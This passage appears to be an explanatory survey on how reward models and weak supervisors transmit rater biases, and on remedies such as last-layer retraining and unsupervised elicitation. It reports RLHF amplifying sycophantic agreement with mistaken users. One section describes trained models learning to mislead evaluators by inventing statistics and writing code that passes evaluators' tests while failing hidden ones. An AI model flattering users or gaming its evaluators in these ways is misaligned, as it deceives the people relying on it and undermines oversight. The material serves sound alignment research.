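The two Skywork-Qwen models had the same training but differ in size, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one sided with wrong users much less often. It was also better at favoring high stated confidence on questions it got right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.18 for the larger model and 0.07 for the smaller one. This is some evidence that larger reward models rely less on these cues, but it comes from only one pair. The smaller model probably also got more of its answers right by luck, and a suggestion can easily overturn a lucky answer.

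Training seems to matter at least as much as size. The two Llama models have about 8 billion parameters each, but one sided with wrong users nearly twice as often as the other. Fein and colleagues did not test the raters whose choices trained these models, so we can't tell from the results which of these biases came from the raters.

They also tried to remove each bias from the finished reward models by projecting a direction out of the activations, much as concept ablation does during training. This reduced the effects of length and hedging with little loss of overall accuracy. For agreement, they couldn't reduce support for users who were wrong without side effects, such as less support for users who were right.

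### Optimizing against the score

Even if a reward model copies its raters exactly, training an assistant to maximize the score can greatly strengthen a mild habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this training with the reward model held fixed. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high scores.

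Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, which gives agreement an advantage of 0.41 in the score. Suppose also that the assistant agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, and that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share a lower one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β.

| Strength of optimization (β) | Assistant agrees with mistaken users |
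|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters and the reward model are the same in every row. But if the assistant had almost never agreed with mistaken users before training, moderate optimization would have little of that behavior to amplify.

Whether agreement increases depends on how strongly raters favor it as well as how often. For weak optimization, Shapira and colleagues show that the sign of the average log-odds decides the direction, provided the reward model can fit the raters' preferences. For example, suppose an agreeing answer beats nine of ten possible corrections 60% of the time but loses to the tenth 99% of the time. The average log-odds is

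(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

Optimization would then reduce agreement, although raters favor it in most comparisons, because the one excellent correction scores so highly.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model produce N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

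This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers adopted users' mistaken beliefs less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, such as giving more favorable feedback on work the user claimed to like. The model was already sycophantic in some ways when that training began, so pretraining or earlier fine-tuning probably contributed.

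Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made answers much longer. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the rise in score came from higher scores at a given length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also trained a model on WebGPT questions with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the learned reward. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time.

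### More convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimization misleads people as well as reward models. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

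The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
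| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

The experiment shows the effect of optimizing against an imperfect score, but it doesn't show that a reward model learned a cue from its raters. The programming task used no learned reward model. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests. In the reading task, the reward models did learn from human judgments, but the experiment can't separate the raters' mistakes from errors the reward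 models added. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the problem was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The trained models were persuasive in ways that length and tone alone would not reveal. On the reading task, they invented statistics and defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, even though it failed the evaluator's first test.

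## Training on a few trusted labels, easy tasks or no labels

A developer can depend less on the raters' labels by adding a few labels from a more reliable source, training on easier tasks that people can label correctly, or using no labels at all. Unlike deleting the raters' cue or naming it in an inoculation prompt, these methods don't require the developer to know what the cue is.

### Following the cue while representing the concept

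A few reliable labels can correct a student only if the student still represents the target concept. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that image networks usually do. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in half, 95% or all of the images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

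| Training images where background matches bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on unusual backgrounds, and such backgrounds usually caused it to misclassify the birds in its worst group. With the backgrounds removed, it classified the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced images.

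Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the trained network and replaced only its last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of correctly labeled examples, about 500 images for Waterbirds, with equal numbers from each group. They did the same on three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the cue is gender. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the cue is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cue is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

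The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after replacing the last layer. For the two right-hand columns, the original network trained without any minority-group examples.

| Dataset | Before | After | No minority examples: before | No minority examples: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
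| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The small balanced set alone could not have taught a network to recognize birds, since training every layer from scratch on it gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6% on Waterbirds. Most of the knowledge came from pretraining. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% when the researchers gave it a new last layer. The same procedure reached only 73.1% on CelebA, so the biased training had added useful features on that dataset.

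Sometimes the network hasn't learned the concept. In one artificial dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the vehicle was the target. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, a network trained from scratch learned little about vehicles that a new last layer could use. It learned the vehicles well when the two didn't match in 1% of the images.

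In all of these tests, any conflict cases in the training data had correct labels. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, training the network to classify the background, with the bird as the misleading feature. This gives the same labels as the rule labeler that labels every image with water "waterbird". Every training label followed the background, but on the worst group only 77.4% of the network's answers did, compared with 93.1% when the test images contained no bird. The network mostly learned the rule, but the birds still influenced its answers, so it must still have represented them.

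Burns and colleagues ran a related test on language models fine-tuned on a weak model's labels. They used true labels to fit a linear probe to the fine-tuned models' final activations. The table gives average accuracy over several language tasks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with true labels on the original student | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then probe with true labels | 78% |
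| Fine-tuning the whole student on true labels | 82% |

Training on flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read out, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. The probe also did noticeably better than a student fine-tuned only on the weak labels. But these weak labels came from small models, whose errors are harder to learn than a keyword labeler's.

### Finding conflict cases to label

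If a student represents both the cue and the concept, trusted labels only have to show which one to use. In the review example, one correct label on a conflict case is enough to tell the word rule from sentiment, while correct labels on the other reviews fit both. If a developer picks n reviews at random and a fraction c of all reviews are conflict cases, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − c)^n

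With c = 0.2, 20 reviews give a 99% chance of at least one conflict case. With c = 0.001, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 reviews. A real student also has far more than two features available (2,048 in the Waterbirds network), so it needs more than one conflict case.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, confirmed that the benefit of retraining depends heavily on the conflict cases. Earlier work had suggested that retraining the last layer on new data helps even when those data are as imbalanced as the training set. They found that it doesn't, and that the apparent benefit came from better-balanced data. But the original labels in their datasets were already correct. If a model had first been trained on a rule labeler's labels, even an unbalanced trusted sample would add new information, because it would reverse the labels on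 the conflict cases.

Balancing the groups also requires knowing what the groups are. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, looked for informative examples without this knowledge. They compared a fully trained network with a copy saved early in training and requested labels only where the two disagreed. These examples came from the worst groups more often than random ones did. With as few as 20 requested labels, the method reached 93.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 92.4% for a fully balanced set. On CelebA it reached 83.9%, compared with 87.0% for the balanced set. They still used a small set of examples with known groups to choose their settings.

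Comparing an early copy of the student with the final one could suit weak-to-strong training, because students often learn the concept first and a small model's errors later. The two copies would then disagree on many of the supervisor's mistakes. But if the student learns to rely on a keyword almost immediately, both copies will rely on it, and comparing them won't reveal the mistakes it causes.

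Asking for accurate labels where the student is least certain has a similar weakness. A student that has learned a keyword rule can be just as certain on conflict cases as elsewhere, as BERT was in Dong and colleagues' experiments, so this method could easily pass over the examples that matter most. Mallen and Belrose tried it in their study of labeling budgets, in which a student trained first on weak labels and then on accurate ones, and an accurate label was assumed to cost ten times as much as a weak one. On a budget worth 257 accurate labels, the student reached 77% accuracy with the best mix, which had more than 1,000 labels, about a tenth of them accurate. Using the accurate labels on the student's least certain examples raised this to 79%, a gain within the margin of error.

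Their results also suggest that stronger students need fewer trusted labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 accurate labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew, but even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. None of the weak labels in these experiments came from a cue.

Replacing the last layer may be less effective outside standard benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but the models remain susceptible to spurious cues. The harder problem is that some tasks may have no trusted labels at all, because no person can tell which answers are right.

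### Training on easy tasks

Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels from an easier task, in the hope that the student will apply the same concept to a harder one. For example, a developer who wants a model to recognize correct solutions to difficult math problems could train it on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

This can avoid a cue only if the easy examples include conflict cases. A person can easily label "Nothing wonderful about it", which breaks the word rule, so a few reviews like it would count strongly against that rule. But some cues fail only on hard examples that nobody can label correctly, such as the tampered video in Christiano and colleagues' story of the diamond.

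The concept may also fail to carry over from the easy task to the hard one. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, say that training on easy data doesn't work that well in practice when the hard data differ enough from the easy data.

### Letting the model label its own data

Unsupervised elicitation uses no true labels from either task. It assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as correctness and helpfulness, and looks for labels that fit one of them.

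Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels D that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The score of a set is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability. To calculate it, ICM shows the model every labeled example except one and takes the log of the probability the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for each example and adds up the results. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem that are both labeled correct. The number α sets the balance between the two.

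Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples (eight usually works well) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favoring unlabeled ones that have a logical connection to those already labeled. The search can also return to an example and change its label.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the current labels.
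4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Calculate Δ, the change in U(D). Accept the new labels if Δ is positive, and otherwise accept them with probability e^(Δ/T).
6. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

The number T, called the temperature, lets the search escape from a poor start. The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 when T = 10, but only a 14% chance when T = 1. When the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

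No part of the score measures whether the labels are true. Suppose the model is labeling 100 reviews. If the labels follow sentiment and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95, P(D) is 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5. Random labels with a probability of 0.5 each would score −69, so the search would choose sentiment over noise by a wide margin. But if the model gave labels based on the word list a probability of 0.97 each, they would score −3, and the search would choose them over the sentiment labels.

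Checking for contradictions wouldn't prevent this. In a comparison task, the check rejects a model that rates A better than B and also B better than A, which rules out useless solutions such as giving every example the same label. But a model could pass the check by judging which text contains more of the listed words, just as it could by judging which is more favorable.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. It treats coherence as a measure of how compactly the pretrained model can describe a set of behaviors, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior closely matches the process that generated the data.

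### Where ICM succeeds and fails

Models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on true labels on math solutions and on questions about common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, ICM fell somewhat short of true labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but not with a 70-billion-parameter one. On judgments of which chatbot answer was more helpful and harmless, models trained on ICM's labels did better than models trained on labels from single human annotators.

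Wen and colleagues also chose a task at which language models are much better than people. Each example paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task was to pick the post more likely to be by the man. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and only 53.8% of the 48 training pairs. ICM reached 80%, the same as with true labels, and prompting the model with the human labels did worse.

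This is good evidence that a model can do better without weak labels than with them. But these weak labels are right only 53.8% of the time, which is close to random, while a keyword labeler is fairly accurate and makes predictable mistakes. The task also has no cue that competes with a concept, since the only evidence about the author is the topic and style of the post.

The researchers then designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun.

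A supervisor who labeled the pairs by this rule could probably have taught it to the model, since models readily learn keyword rules from labels. Without labels, the model couldn't learn the preference. This is useful when the keyword is an unwanted cue, but it is a problem if the developer wants the model to prefer responses with that keyword.

### Consistency does not single out the truth

The sun is an obscure feature to judge poems by, but an unwanted feature is a more serious problem when it is very prominent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier unsupervised method that trains a linear probe on a model's activations.

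CCS presents each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property because exactly one of the two answers is right, but so does any other yes-or-no feature. A probe that scored "yes" highly for reviews containing a listed word and "no" highly for the rest would be perfectly confident and consistent while ignoring sentiment.

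Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency that CCS looks for. In their experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

### Tests with competing features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They used three datasets to set the target concept against another feature:

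- **GSM8K** contains school math problems. Each prompt showed a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which was more correct. The researchers added a cue to one of the two, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer. In another, the solution had extra punctuation. In the third, it was in the past or future tense.
- **LIAR** contains political statements from a fact-checking site. The prompt asked either whether a statement was factually correct or whether it was left-wing, and in these data the two are uncorrelated.
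- **Civil Comments** contains comments from a news site. The prompt asked about one property, such as whether a comment was sexually explicit, while other comments in the data had a competing property, such as toxicity.

In the math task, the cue was unrelated to which solution was correct, so a model that relied only on it would be right half the time.

All of these tests used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers compared prompts, probes and two new approaches they hoped would do better: combining many probes, and mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easy task.

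| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The question alone |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The model's own answers as examples, updated over several rounds |
| CCS | Confident, opposite scores for "yes" and "no" |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction in which the difference between "yes" and "no" activations varies most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | True labels for simple number comparisons |
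| CCS with easy labels | A weighted sum of the CCS loss and the loss on the easy task |
| Ensembles | 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, weighted by agreement with each other or by success on the easy task |

They also tested random baselines, as well as prompts and probes that used true labels from the task itself, to show what was achievable.

On the math problems, the effect depended on the cue. The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a changed tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Unlike the other two cues, the endorsement is also reasonable evidence in ordinary life, where a professor's answer is usually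 right.

On the political statements, every method predicted political leaning when prompted for it. When prompted for factual correctness, every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except the ensembles of PCA directions still gave predictions that matched political leaning better than correctness. The easy-to-hard probe had trained on correct labels for number comparisons, but these contain no political leaning, so the probe could not learn from them to ignore it.

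The result was similar for the comments. Even with a prompt about sexual explicitness, the labels from all of these methods except the bootstrapped prompt matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

The researchers conclude that most methods label by the most salient feature, whatever the prompt asks for. But they didn't measure salience separately. They inferred that political leaning was more salient than correctness because the methods kept finding it. The methods may also have found political leaning because a model can often judge it from a statement's wording, whereas checking whether the statement is true requires knowledge that a model of this size may lack.

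The results for the fully unsupervised probes, if anything, overstate how well they work without labels. Such a probe can separate two kinds of claim but does not identify which kind is true, so the researchers used true labels to decide. A developer without true labels would need another way to do this.

### How much the combined methods helped

The ensembles were more robust to some of these features, but neither new approach was reliable. The PCA ensembles avoided political leaning, and the bootstrapped prompt, which is not an ensemble, did best at avoiding toxicity, so no single method handled both.

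PCA ensembles might do better because they reduce the influence of the most prominent direction. But when the researchers gave each probe in their ensembles the same spread of scores, so that none would dominate, performance got worse on the math problems with the professor's endorsement. An earlier method that groups similar activations before training didn't noticeably help with the endorsement cue either.

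Labels from an easy task were more useful when the behavior of interest was rare. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues had models separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The imbalance didn't affect this probe because its training data contained no commands.

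The methods were also poor at recognizing questions that had no correct answer. When the data mixed math solutions with statements of political values, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was about as confident on the values as on the math. A developer therefore can't rely on low confidence to show that a method is predicting something other than truth.

These experiments did not include ICM or any other fine-tuning. The bootstrapped prompt is the closest substitute, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that it produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues also left out weak-to-strong methods, though they note that some use confidence losses similar to the unsupervised techniques they tested.

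### When both approaches fail together

A model trained on a supervisor's labels may learn the supervisor's cue, while a model trained without them may learn whichever concept is most salient to it. Which method is safer depends on whether the cue and the most salient concept are the same.

For film reviews, a method that finds the most salient concept has a good chance of finding sentiment, because Si and colleagues' GPT-3 models were much more likely to use sentiment than cues such as punctuation and individual words. A developer whose supervisor is a word list might well do better without its labels.

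For political statements, the shortcut in a weak supervisor's labels could easily be the same feature that unsupervised methods find. If a partisan rater marks statements as true when they favor the rater's own side, a student trained on those labels would learn political leaning, and most of the unsupervised methods that Canavan and colleagues tested would find it too. Agreement is a similar case, since raters sometimes reward it and the professor's endorsement was the most damaging of the three math cues. The habits of human raters are common in the text that models learn from, so these habits may often be salient.

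Comparing an unsupervised method's labels with the weak supervisor's could show where trusted labels are most useful. Suppose an unsupervised method labels the 1,000 reviews in the running example and gets sentiment right 95% of the time, on conflict cases and other reviews alike. Its labels would differ from the word-list supervisor's on 190 of the 200 conflict cases and 40 of the other 800 reviews. If a person checked only these 230 reviews, 83% would be conflict cases, compared with 20% of reviews picked at random. If the method had learned to follow the word list instead, there would be few disagreements to check, and the agreement would make both sets of labels seem correct.
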